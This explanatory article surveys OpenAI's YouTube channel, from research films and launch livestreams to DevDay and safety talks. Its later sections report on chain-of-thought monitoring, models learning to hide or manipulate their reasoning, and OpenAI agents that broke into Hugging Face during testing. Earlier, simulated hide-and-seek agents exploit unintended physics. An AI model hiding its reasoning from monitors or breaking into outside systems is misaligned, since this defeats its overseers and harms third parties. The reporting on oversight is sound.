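# OpenAI's YouTube channel: launch livestreams, research videos and the OpenAI Podcast

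## What is on OpenAI's YouTube channel, how did it begin, and who watches it?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and now makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its YouTube channel opened on 9 March 2017, according to *OpenAI YouTube Channel Stats*, a page by vidIQ, which sells analytics to video makers. The channel carries launch livestreams, in which OpenAI staff announce and demonstrate a model or product. It also carries early research videos, short recorded films, talks from the company's developer conference (DevDay), a podcast, and customer films, in which other companies describe how they use an OpenAI product.

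Three terms come up in almost all of this material. A demo shows a model doing a task, live or recorded. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models by score. A system card is the document OpenAI publishes with a model to report its safety tests and known risks.

### The research years

Plushcap, a site that tracks what technology companies publish, keeps a dated list of the channel's uploads, starting in May 2017. The list has 75 entries up to March 2023, the same total Plushcap recorded for the whole channel that July. It therefore looks complete for those years, except for any videos OpenAI has since taken down.

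Of the 75 videos, 62 date from before August 2021, and none of those is about a product customers could buy. Many accompany research papers, with titles such as "Competitive Self-Play" and "Learning a Hierarchy". About 16 concern the computer game Dota 2. Most of the others are talks: five by summer interns in September 2018, a workshop, a robotics symposium, and many by members of OpenAI Scholars, a programme that paid and mentored newcomers to the field. Between November 2019 and July 2021, OpenAI uploaded only Scholars talks, 12 in July 2020 and 11 in May 2021. No video on the list is devoted to GPT-3, the language model that made OpenAI well known among developers in 2020.

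The best-known films of this period came with papers, so a reader can compare what the camera recorded with what the researchers measured.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a "hero", try to destroy a structure in the other team's base. Each team sees only part of the map. OpenAI's first Dota videos, from August 2017, include a one-on-one game against the professional player Dendi at The International, the game's annual championship. By June 2018 the company had a full team of five AI players, called OpenAI Five. In April 2019 it posted the "OpenAI Five Finals" in six parts: a keynote, a panel discussion, two games against the professional team OG, a match with humans and AI players on the same side, and a closing announcement.

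OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, lost both games to an OpenAI system on 13 April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the first time an AI system had beaten the world champions of an esport. The system was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Over ten months, it played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against older versions.

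In the match, OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the researchers removed a few items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules determined the order in which heroes bought items. The network received the game state as data instead of reading it from a screen, so at every step it had all the information visible to its team, while a human has to click around the map to find it. Berner and colleagues did not think this difference biased the comparison much.

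The researchers were more worried that one showpiece match proves little about how a system copes with unusual opponents, so they let the public play OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, and 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. The researchers counted abandoned games as wins, and these made up 3,140 of the 7,215 wins. This hardly affects the result, since excluding all abandoned games leaves 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%, but the short list of heroes is a more serious qualification.

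### Hide-and-seek

"Multi-Agent Hide and Seek", from September 2019, is an animated film about simulated players in a small world of walls, boxes and ramps. Blue hiders try to stay out of sight of red seekers. The hiders score +1 when all of them are hidden and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers score the reverse. Nobody gets points for touching a box or a ramp. The seekers must stand still at the start of each round so the hiders can prepare.

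Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, report six strategies that emerged in turn, each in response to the one before:

- At first the hiders run and the seekers chase.
- After about 25 million rounds the hiders push boxes together and lock them in place as a fort.
- After another 75 million the seekers use ramps to climb in.
- Some 10 million rounds later the hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
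- At 380 million rounds in total, the seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort.
- The hiders then lock every box before they build their shelter.

The researchers had expected no new strategies after the locked ramps, so box "surfing" surprised them. It works because the simulation lets a player push itself along even when it is not standing on the ground, so a player that grips the box under its feet moves the box too. OpenAI wrote in its post on the work that learning systems quite often exploit a simulated environment in ways its builders did not intend.

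The players build forts in the game, but follow-up tests gave little evidence that they had learned a general skill at building. OpenAI gave the trained players new tasks, such as navigation and construction, and compared them with players that had no hide-and-seek training. The trained players did better on many of the tasks, but not drastically. They could move objects precisely inside the game but could not readily use that skill outside it.

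### The robot hand and the Rubik's Cube

In July 2018 OpenAI posted "Learning Dexterity", a video about Dactyl, a system in which a neural network controls a commercially available five-fingered robot hand. In the task OpenAI described, someone places a block in the hand's palm and the hand has to turn it to a given orientation. When it succeeds, it gets a new target. A second video, "Learning Dexterity: Uncut", shows 50 successful rotations in a row in real time.

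Fifty was also the point at which the researchers stopped a trial. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) lists the results of ten trials on the real hand: 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4 and 1, a median of 13. The median was 11.5 when the system located the block with cameras instead of motion-tracking markers, and 28.5 for a version with one wrist joint locked. "Uncut" accurately shows the hand at its best, but a viewer who took it for a typical run would overrate the hand by a factor of roughly two to four.

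The work was scientifically interesting because the network had trained only in simulation. The researchers kept changing the simulated friction, weight, gravity and lighting so that the network would not depend on any one version of the physics. It needed about 100 years of simulated experience, which took about 50 hours to generate. Without the random changes, the median on the real hand fell to zero. In MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube*, Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, recalled being "kind of amazed" by the 2018 result.

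The sequel that article covered came in October 2019, when OpenAI released three films of the same hand with a Rubik's Cube: a main film, "Uncut" and "Perturbations". A conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out the moves, and the neural network had to carry them out one at a time by turning the top face a quarter turn or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) state in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that the problem was sensing and control, since existing software could easily find the solution. Their new method automatically made the simulation harder each time the network reached a set level of performance.

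The researchers tested each version of the system ten times on one fixed scramble, which took 43 steps to complete, 26 of them face turns. The best version completed the scramble in two of its ten trials and got at least halfway in six. Most accounts repeat these results as 20% and 60%, but both come from a cube with built-in sensors that reported the angle of each face by Bluetooth. On a cube without sensors, where the system tracked the faces with cameras alone, it got halfway in two trials and never completed the scramble.

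The scramble was close to the hardest possible, so 20% probably understates the hand's success rate on most cubes. Irpan (2019), in a blog post that called the work "a neat dexterous manipulation result", gave the higher figure, 60%, as the rate for average scrambles, but the researchers had measured it on half of a standard scramble, which takes 15 face turns.

"Uncut" shows one complete solve from a random starting position. It plays in real time and without edits, according to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the blog post released with the films. In "Perturbations" the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tie fingers together, cover the hand with a blanket, and poke the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The hand had not trained for these conditions but still managed several turns and flips under each. Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how often it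 succeeded, so the film is the main evidence, and it shows only that the hand could keep going for a while.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims for neural networks, objected publicly on 19 October 2019. *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* (Wiltz, 2019) describes his objections. He said that the hand had not learned to solve the puzzle, because an existing algorithm did that part. He also said that it failed four times in five on the hardest scrambles, that its skill had not carried over to other objects, and that both the hand and the cube were specially modified. Marcus called the work impressive but proposed another title, "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

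OpenAI staff disputed this. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, wrote of "bad faith criticism", and Marcus replied that his points were facts, in an exchange that The Next Web reproduced. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the robotics work, replied in more detail. He conceded that without sensors in the cube "the results are weaker", but denied Marcus's claim that the success rate for a full scramble without sensors was zero.

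The published numbers support Marcus's position on that last point, though Zaremba may have been thinking of other runs. OpenAI has a fair defence on the solver, since it named Kociemba's algorithm in its post and gave both the 60% and the 20% rates. It did not mention there that those rates came from the cube with sensors, or that the camera-only version had never completed a full scramble.

Critics also objected to the videos themselves. In *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, Liang and Kurenkov argued that the caveats were clear in the paper but missing from the blog post and the "slickly produced" main video. They also disliked the video's clips of small children, which invited a comparison between the training method and the way people learn. The Washington Post claimed in a headline that the hand had learned to solve the cube on its own, "just like a human". Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's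 founders, said the company was contacting outlets to correct coverage of that kind. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University had a narrower objection. He called demos "terrific" but criticized the use of "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of spreading research. People made similar arguments about demos once the channel had products to show.

### The turn to products

That happened in August 2021, when OpenAI uploaded seven videos about Codex, a model that turned plain English instructions into computer code. One was a recorded live demo, and others showed the model writing a small space game and taking a first-grade mathematics test. (OpenAI later reused the name Codex for a coding agent, the subject of the customer films discussed below.) The change was slow at first. The channel gained only three videos in 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November without a launch video.

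In March 2023 OpenAI posted three videos for GPT-4, including a livestream for developers, and product material dominated the channel from then on. OpenAI uploaded 11 videos in November 2023, most of them talks from the first DevDay. The first customer films on Plushcap's list, about the drug maker Moderna and the health insurer Oscar, date from April 2024. By December 2025 the channel had 415 videos, more than five times as many as in July 2023.

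### Subscribers and views

YouTube shows viewers' ages and countries only to a channel's owner, so outsiders have to rely on public counts, such as subscribers. The channel had 607,000 subscribers in July 2023. Plushcap's *OpenAI YouTube Trends* lists 1.41 million in January 2025 and 2.09 million in October 2026. The largest monthly gains over that period were 120,000 in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5, and 120,000 in October 2025, when it held DevDay. Growth has since slowed. In nine of the twelve months to October 2026, the count rose by 10,000, the smallest increase that YouTube's rounded public figures can show.

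The channel grew far more in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's new voice feature, than in any month of 2025 or 2026. Plushcap recorded a rise of about 300,000 subscribers that month, to 1.18 million, while the channel's total views went from 32.8 million to 48.4 million. The increase of 15.7 million views includes 26 new videos and all the older ones, so the launch recording must have had fewer views than that at the May count. The upper limit for the research films is even less precise. In July 2023, all 75 videos on the channel, including those on hide-and-seek and GPT-4, had 23.3 million views in total, an average of about 311,000.

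Between launches the traffic is modest. On most days in June 2025, vidIQ logged between 14,000 and 50,000 new views. It also logged a fall of 792,204 in the channel's lifetime total on 23 June, probably because OpenAI had removed a video. Two days later, the total for the channel's eight years was 74.67 million.

Five short customer films about Codex then passed that total in about two months. SocialPruf's *OpenAI (@openai) Youtube Stats & Analytics*, another tracker's page, counted 123 million views on 289 videos in the year to June 2026. The five films, all one to two months old at the time, had 91.0 million of those views, or 74%, but very few likes.

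| Video | Views | Likes | Likes per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Codex Unlocks for Notion | 29.4 million | 817 | 0.03 |
| What Codex Unlocks for Wasmer | 19.4 million | 211 | 0.01 |
| What Codex Unlocks for Braintrust | 17.8 million | 161 | 0.01 |
| What Codex Unlocks for Ryan Hendler, dev at me&u | 12.8 million | 584 | 0.05 |
| What Codex Unlocks for Ramp | 11.6 million | 553 | 0.05 |
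| Introducing GPT-5 | 3.0 million | 71,000 | 23.7 |

The Notion film has 29.4 million views and 817 likes, or about 0.03 likes per thousand views. "Introducing GPT-5" has 3 million views and 71,000 likes, or 23.7 per thousand, a rate some 850 times higher. The first episode of the podcast has 589,000 views and 12,900 likes, or 21.9 per thousand.

Paid advertising would produce this pattern. YouTube can count a view when a film runs as an advertisement before another video, and people waiting for that video seldom stop to like the advertisement. This explanation is an inference, because SocialPruf does not separate paid views from unpaid ones. Different tastes among viewers of business films could also explain part of the gap, but hardly a factor of 850. The tracker also shows no comments on any of the five films, but these zeros may be missing data, since it shows no likes on a few popular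 launch videos.

Whatever the cause, the five films distort the channel's averages. OpenAI's videos drew about 5 likes per thousand views over the year with the films included, and about 19 without them. The other 284 videos had roughly 32 million views, an average of 113,000 each.

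## How does OpenAI use the channel to launch products?

OpenAI's big launches on YouTube follow a routine. The company teases the event on social media, then its staff go live at about 10 a.m. Pacific time. They show benchmark scores, run demos and tell viewers who will get the product and when. OpenAI also posts short clips or films alongside the recording. The GPT-5 launch on 7 August 2025 is the most developed example, with nearly all of these parts.

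### The GPT-5 launch, step by step

OpenAI teased the GPT-5 launch with a post on X that read "LIVE5TREAM THURSDAY 10AM PT". 9to5Mac covered the post in *OpenAI teases GPT-5 release for ChatGPT* and pointed out the 5 in place of the S. OpenAI also offers an email alert an hour before each stream, and the sign-up form asks for a work email address.

A thread on the company's developer forum, *Release of GPT-5* (2025), lists 18 presenters, all OpenAI staff. Two outsiders joined them on stage: one presenter's wife, and Michael Truell, chief executive of Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models. According to the thread, comments are usually off during the streams.

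*LIVE* (2025), a machine-made transcript of The Sun's rebroadcast, gives the running order. The stream lasted about an hour and a quarter.

| Starts at | Part of the stream |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | Sam Altman, the chief executive, introduces GPT-5 |
| 2:35 | Benchmark scores |
| 5:05 | Who gets the model, and when |
| 6:24 | Demos: a physics lesson, a eulogy, an app for learning French |
| 21:25 | Voice, personalities and memory in ChatGPT |
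| 28:02 | Safety training, then training data |
| 32:27 | A cancer patient describes how she used ChatGPT |
| 38:58 | Coding, new features for developers, more benchmark scores |
| 47:48 | Coding demos: a bug, a finance dashboard, a castle game |
| 1:03 | Michael Truell of Cursor |
| 1:09 | Business customers and prices |
| 1:13 | Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, closes |

Demos fill about half the time. The first block of benchmark scores took two and a half minutes, and the researcher who presented it warned that such tests "aren't everything". Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, later said demos were preferable because the models were close to the top of some tests, where people learn little when a score rises from 98% to 99%. Altman promised a team of PhD-level experts "in your pocket", and three colleagues repeated the pocket image in their own segments.

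The demos were live, but the presenters had chosen every task and limited what could go wrong. Yann Dubois asked GPT-5 for a web app to teach his partner French, with flashcards, a quiz and a game in which a mouse eats cheese. He pasted the same request into several browser tabs, explaining that the answers vary and a user can pick a favourite. This also made it much more likely that one would work on stage. He opened three and said one was not his favourite. Adi Ganesh entered the request for a 3D castle game, then switched to a version GPT-5 had made earlier, "just to save some time". GPT-5 did build the finance dashboard during the broadcast, in about five minutes. The presenters were mostly open about their preparation.

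The guests added a personal account, which a benchmark cannot provide. The patient, who had received three cancer diagnoses within a week, said she had pasted a biopsy report into ChatGPT hours before she could reach her doctor. Later, when her doctors disagreed about radiation, she said she used it to weigh the decision. No doctor took part in the conversation with the guests.

Truell gave GPT-5 a bug that had been open for three weeks in OpenAI's own software library. He judged the resulting changes "roughly correct" and left merging them until after the show. He called GPT-5 the smartest coding model Cursor had tried, but Cursor also had an interest in the launch, since it made GPT-5 the default for new users that day. When Brockman asked what GPT-5 could not do, Truell said he would like it to run the programs it writes, look at the result and check its own work.

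During the stream, OpenAI said that most ChatGPT users, including those who pay nothing, would get GPT-5 that day, and large companies and universities the week after. Developers could also start at once, paying $1.25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they send to the model and $10 per million it writes. A viewer who liked a demo could therefore try the product almost immediately, which is a large part of why streams help sell products.

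### Five invited developers

OpenAI had prepared another video for the same day. Simon Willison (2025), an independent programmer who blogs about language models, disclosed that it came out of a "preview event" at OpenAI's headquarters, to which the company invited him a couple of weeks before the launch. He had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a waiver allowing OpenAI to use the footage. The developers Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang were also there. They got early access to the new models and were paid to spend a couple of hours experimenting with them in front of a professional camera crew.

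Willison wrote that most of his moments in the finished film were about drawings of pelicans, which he often uses to test new models. In a longer post that day, he called GPT-5 his "new favorite model" but said it was not a dramatic departure from earlier ones.

Browne praised GPT-5 after his early access, but many users disliked the model they got, and some called him a shill. Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, a blog post from the week after the launch, describes a follow-up video in which Browne said that the public GPT-5 was not the one he had tested. He denied that the event had influenced him. The post casts doubt on this and argues that early access and a part in the marketing amplify whatever enthusiasm a guest already has.

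*How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding*, from Wang's publication Latent Space, offers another explanation. It attributes the poor first reactions to people who had read headlines and seen faulty charts but had not used the model for real work. It reports that opinion then improved, as it had after o1. Both accounts can be partly right. Two hours of filmed experiments is a short trial for a model people will use all day, and everyone in the film had accepted OpenAI's invitation and money and let the company choose which footage to keep.

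### How the form grew

On stage, Brockman traced the format back to the 2021 Codex demo, "a live stream much like this one". The next important livestream, for GPT-4 in March 2023, was still for developers. The other two GPT-4 videos on Plushcap's list for that month, "Introducing GPT-4" and "What can you do with GPT-4?", had titles suited to a general audience.

The GPT-4o livestream on 13 May 2024 was for the general public. The Friday before, Altman had posted on X that the news was "not gpt-5, not a search engine" but felt "like magic", and Dataconomy (2024) was covering the event minutes before it began. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, hosted the stream and stressed that the model would bring "GPT-4 level intelligence to everyone, including our free users". That line makes Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024) accessible to readers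 with no interest in software.

The presentation took about 26 minutes. In *OpenAI's Spring Update Event, GPT-4o, Apple Hardware at the OpenAI Event*, Cybart counted two to three dozen people in the audience and judged from the applause that they were employees. He also noted that the event took place one day before Google's annual developer conference.

Plushcap lists 22 companion clips for that month. Six have titles beginning with "Live demo" and probably come from the stream. The other 16 each show a single use, such as telling dad jokes, singing "Happy Birthday", preparing for an interview or meeting a dog. People can understand and share these clips without the rest of the presentation. OpenAI added more in June, including one on learning a language with Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature.

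OpenAI has also used clips to launch a product without a livestream. In September 2024, it released a first version of o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers, and posted 14 videos about it on the channel. Eleven covered OpenAI's work on the model or showed it doing tasks such as puzzles and coding. The other three featured users: Catherine Brownstein on genetics, Mario Krenn on quantum physics and Scott Wu on coding.

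### The 12 Days of OpenAI

Three months later OpenAI went to the other extreme, with a livestream every weekday from 5 to 20 December 2024. InfoQ's *Recap of OpenAI Highlights Key Updates in 12-Day "Shipmas"* went through the announcements:

- **Day 1:** the full o1 model, and ChatGPT Pro, a subscription for $200 a month
- **Day 2:** a larger research programme for reinforcement fine-tuning, which lets developers train a specialist model with little data
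- **Day 3:** Sora, which makes videos from text or images
- **Day 4:** Canvas, a side panel for editing text and code
- **Day 5:** ChatGPT's answers in Apple's Siri
- **Day 6:** live video in Advanced Voice Mode, so ChatGPT can respond to what a user's camera shows, and a Santa voice
- **Day 7:** Projects, for keeping related files and chats together
- **Day 8:** ChatGPT Search, first introduced that October
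- **Day 9:** o1 and other tools for developers
- **Day 10:** free calls to ChatGPT by telephone, up to 15 minutes
- **Day 11:** closer links between ChatGPT and other apps
- **Day 12:** a preview of two new reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini

A series like this helps small announcements most. InfoQ gave each day one sentence, so the telephone number got its own entry, as o1 did. Few reporters would have mentioned Projects or the Santa voice if OpenAI had announced everything in a single long keynote.

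For the same reason, some days had little to announce. InfoQ quoted Lukas Haas, who saw "great product launches by OpenAI but few model updates" and thought Google had done the reverse that month. The list of announcements supports his view of OpenAI. Sora had been on the channel since February and o1 since September, so the only major models new to viewers were o3 and o3-mini, which the public could not use yet. But a subscriber may well have cared more about Search or Canvas than about new models. InfoQ also quoted Pratik Desai, who called the series "epic".

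### The DevDay keynotes

At DevDay, OpenAI makes many announcements in one morning to developers who have applied to attend. It has changed how much of the conference it shares on video.

The channel carried the opening keynote and nine talks from the first DevDay, in November 2023, and a recap in December. The main announcements, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI DevDay 2026*, were GPT-4 Turbo, customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs, and the Assistants API, a set of tools for building AI assistants into other software. OpenAI did not livestream the 2024 event, so people who weren't there had to follow written accounts such as Willison's live blog. Willison remarked on the difference when the livestream returned in 2025.

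OpenAI expected more than 1,500 developers at DevDay 2025 and charged $650 for a place. Malik (2025) reported in *OpenAI DevDay 2025* that OpenAI would stream only the keynote. VentureBeat (2025) found the off-camera sessions more revealing because they covered new hardware and the company's demand for computing power. People watching from home saw the product news but missed much of the discussion about OpenAI's direction.

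Willison (2025), in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, followed the keynote minute by minute. It lasted under an hour and had four parts:

- **Apps inside ChatGPT.** The demo used Coursera, Canva and the property site Zillow, and the apps from Canva and Zillow were due that day.
- **Agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user.** Christina Huang of OpenAI gave herself eight minutes to build one for the DevDay website with a new kit, AgentKit.
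- **Coding.** The Codex agent left its preview phase and gained a connection to the messaging service Slack.
- **Models.** Developers got access to GPT-5 Pro, a cheaper voice model and the video model Sora 2.

An independent writer in the room made some of the demos easier to judge. Huang finished in time, and Willison soon found Huang's agent working on the public website. Romain Huet, also of OpenAI, showed a program that controlled a camera above the stage. Codex had worked on the program for more than 13 minutes beforehand, but it added working support for a game controller during the keynote. The voice assistant turned on the stage lights when Huet asked, but Willison wrote that it "didn't really do much" when Huet told it to do something fun with them.

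DevDay 2026, on 29 September, was larger again. Constantin (2026), in *'We now have an AI research intern'*, reported an audience of 2,500 developers, and OpenAI counted "more than 20 major announcements" in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI had promised a public stream of the keynote, and Constantin's article includes a still from it. The most prominent launch was Dots, AI agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. Altman also introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, and a $500 Pro plan. In the same week, OpenAI shelved a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in safety evaluations.

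*The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* (Scribner, 2026) gave full entries to only five launches. These were Dots, Sol, a shared workspace called ChatGPT Space, a tool for automating routine decisions, and Codex in the cloud. This is only one article, but it illustrates a drawback of announcing everything at once. In December 2024 even a telephone line had its own day, while most of the 20 launches at the conference had to compete with Dots for attention.

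OpenAI also hosts people who will spread the news. Willison disclosed that he received a free ticket in both 2025 and 2026. He sat in the "press/influencer section" in 2025, and *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog* (Willison, 2026) places him in the "creator" area the following year.

### Fewer streams, and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has held fewer launch livestreams since late 2025. Its livestream page lists seven livestreams between June and October of that year: ChatGPT for Business, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, a voice model for developers, DevDay, the web browser Atlas, and one called "Built to benefit everyone" on 28 October. The next was for ChatGPT Images 2.0, on 21 April 2026, nearly six months later. Two more followed on 8 and 9 July, for a new ChatGPT Voice and for ChatGPT Work.

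A copy of the list from 13 October 2026 still lacks the DevDay keynote from two weeks earlier, so other streams may be missing too. Even with DevDay added, the list has four streams in almost a year, compared with seven in the five months before that.

On 2 April 2026, during the long gap, OpenAI announced that it was buying TBPN, a live talk show about technology and business. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) interpreted the deal as an effort to shape the public conversation about AI, and reported that the show would keep its editorial independence. Altman wrote that he did not expect its hosts "to go any easier on us". OpenAI has not linked the purchase to the drop in launch streams, but the deal gives it a stake in regular live coverage, which its own channel does not provide.

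OpenAI broke most clearly with its routine on 3 September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as its most important model in years. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, describes a closed briefing for journalists, with launch materials sent out in advance. Brockman ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

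The Astra launch had the usual elements. Researchers spoke about the training, and OpenAI published benchmark scores and demonstrated Astra making a 3D game and preparing a legal agreement. A promotional film on X began with a 1980s recording of a person asking a computer to draw a yellow circle, then showed OpenAI employees telling Astra to turn one into a rocket and a game. Selected business customers got access first, then paying ChatGPT users over the following days.

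Astra probably had no public launch stream of the usual kind. Neither Franzen's detailed report nor OpenAI's list mentions one, though the list is weak evidence given the DevDay omission. However, on 11 September OpenAI's *GPT-TV*, a web page that imitates a television set and says "Powered by GPT-6 Astra", had a channel labelled "Livestream". What played on it is unknown and may have been unrelated to the launch.

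When OpenAI briefs reporters privately, those reporters can add caveats in their coverage that OpenAI's staff have little reason to raise in a livestream. For example, Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar problems. Franzen told readers that this score was hard to compare with other models' scores, because OpenAI had run Astra inside its own supporting software and the other models could have had different set-ups. The advantage of a livestream is that it leaves a complete recording that anyone can check later, while the public knows the Astra briefing only through the parts that reporters chose to quote.

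After DevDay, OpenAI continued to launch products in writing, with articles in its *Recent news* on a wider release of GPT-6 on 7 October and a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. No launch livestream is known between DevDay and early December 2026.

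## What does the channel say about safety, in launches and in the podcast?

On 20 December 2024, the last of the 12 Days of OpenAI, the company previewed o3, then its strongest reasoning model. The livestream ran for about 21 minutes, according to Willison's (2024) minute-by-minute log, *Live blog*. Altman said at the start that researchers could apply to take part in "public safety testing", and ten minutes later a colleague said that o3-mini, the smaller model, was open to safety researchers. The presenters returned to safety for roughly the last three minutes. Benchmark scores and a coding demo took up most of the rest of the stream.

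OpenAI used part of those three minutes to invite outside researchers to apply by 10 January to test o3-mini, and later the full o3. Altman planned to release o3-mini around the end of January, so anyone who applied on the last day would have had about three weeks at most before the launch.

The presenters then discussed deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The model can then consider, for example, whether a user is trying to trick it into helping with something harmful.

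A chart compared how well models resisted such tricks with how well they avoided refusing harmless requests. On the first measure, o1 scored about 0.9 and GPT-4o about 0.4. Willison's description of the chart has no point for o3, so viewers saw benchmark scores for the new model but safety scores only for models already released.

Safety had an even smaller share of the GPT-5 launch in August 2025. One segment covered both safety and training data in less than four and a half minutes, or under 6% of the stream. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", meaning it answers as fully as it safely can instead of refusing outright. The stream also included a faulty chart on deception, which the next section covers.

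The o3 safety segment covered a method and a testing programme, and Willison's log includes no specific risk that OpenAI had found in the model. A short segment is not in itself a sign of neglect, because a launch livestream is a sales event and OpenAI puts the detail in the system card.

### "Built to benefit everyone"

OpenAI said much more about safety in a stream on 28 October 2025 that launched no product. The company had just become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that is legally required to also consider a public purpose. In the 62-minute recording (OpenAI, 2025), Altman and Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained their plans and took questions from viewers.

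Pachocki divided safety into five layers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. A viewer's notes, *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety*, place the start of this part at about 8:17 and record what each layer covers:

- **Value alignment:** what the AI fundamentally cares about, and what it does when its objectives are unclear or conflict
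- **Goal alignment:** how it follows instructions and interacts with people
- **Reliability:** whether it can be trusted on easy tasks and admits uncertainty on hard ones
- **Adversarial robustness:** whether it withstands deliberate attacks by people or other AIs
- **Systemic safety:** protections that do not depend on the AI's good behaviour, such as limits on the data and devices it can use

He called value alignment the most important long-term question and said it was "definitely not solved yet". He reasoned that people cannot write complete instructions for problems at or beyond the edge of human ability, so the model has to rely on its own principles for whatever the instructions leave out. OpenAI had posted a film on a simpler form of the problem, "Aligning AI systems with human intent", in 2022. That year the company also introduced InstructGPT, a model that learned from people's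 ratings to follow instructions.

Pachocki was most hopeful about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If OpenAI rewarded a model for having good thoughts, the model might learn to hide bad ones. So the company leaves parts of the reasoning alone during training, which lets researchers read them as evidence of what the model is doing. He said OpenAI already used this method a lot internally.

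He also said that nobody can prove the method works, and called it "somewhat fragile" because it depends on a clean boundary between reasoning that OpenAI supervises and reasoning that it does not. This is one reason ChatGPT shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning. If the full text were part of the product, OpenAI would find it very hard not to supervise it.

That boundary has since weakened. Less than a year later, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain of thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any of it down. Pachocki thought these problems might be solvable,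 but anyone who watches only the October recording will get too favourable a view of chain-of-thought monitoring.

Pachocki's essay also went further than the stream in saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, but he also argued that the need for defences against dangerous AI was the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn (2026) called this argument circular in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, because it makes more powerful AI the answer to the dangers of powerful AI.

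In the October question session, a viewer named Ronak asked about working with rival labs. Altman said he expected labs to share safety techniques and standards, and could also imagine the whole world wanting to study the matter together before "a recursive self improvement phase", in which AI systems build their own successors. The viewer who took the notes welcomed OpenAI's openness about its plans but wondered whether Altman would do what he said.

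### The research intern

In the same stream, OpenAI set itself the goals of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder attributes the targets to Pachocki, while TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* quotes Altman calling them "plausible", so both men probably spoke about them. The stream included a warning that the dates might be completely wrong.

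OpenAI announced in writing on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target "according to our measurements". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the company's own figures, people had still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' work.

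Altman repeated the claim in his DevDay keynote on 29 September: "We now have an AI research intern." Constantin reported that Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, then told the audience that the company's models completed more than a third of day-long research tasks with no human help. Her figure is consistent with the written account, and both describe an assistant that often needs help. The claim is believable in that limited sense, though OpenAI chose the target, wrote the definition and measured the results.

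In the written announcement, OpenAI also warned that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It said that after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing that summer, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls.

### DevDay 2026 and the shelved model

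The day before the keynote, OpenAI had said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a phrase CBS News used in the headline of *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Shortly before he went on stage, Altman told the business channel CNBC that the model was a little worse on a few evaluations, and he described the decision as an "abundance of caution". He added that safety, monitoring and security "have to stay way ahead of capabilities".

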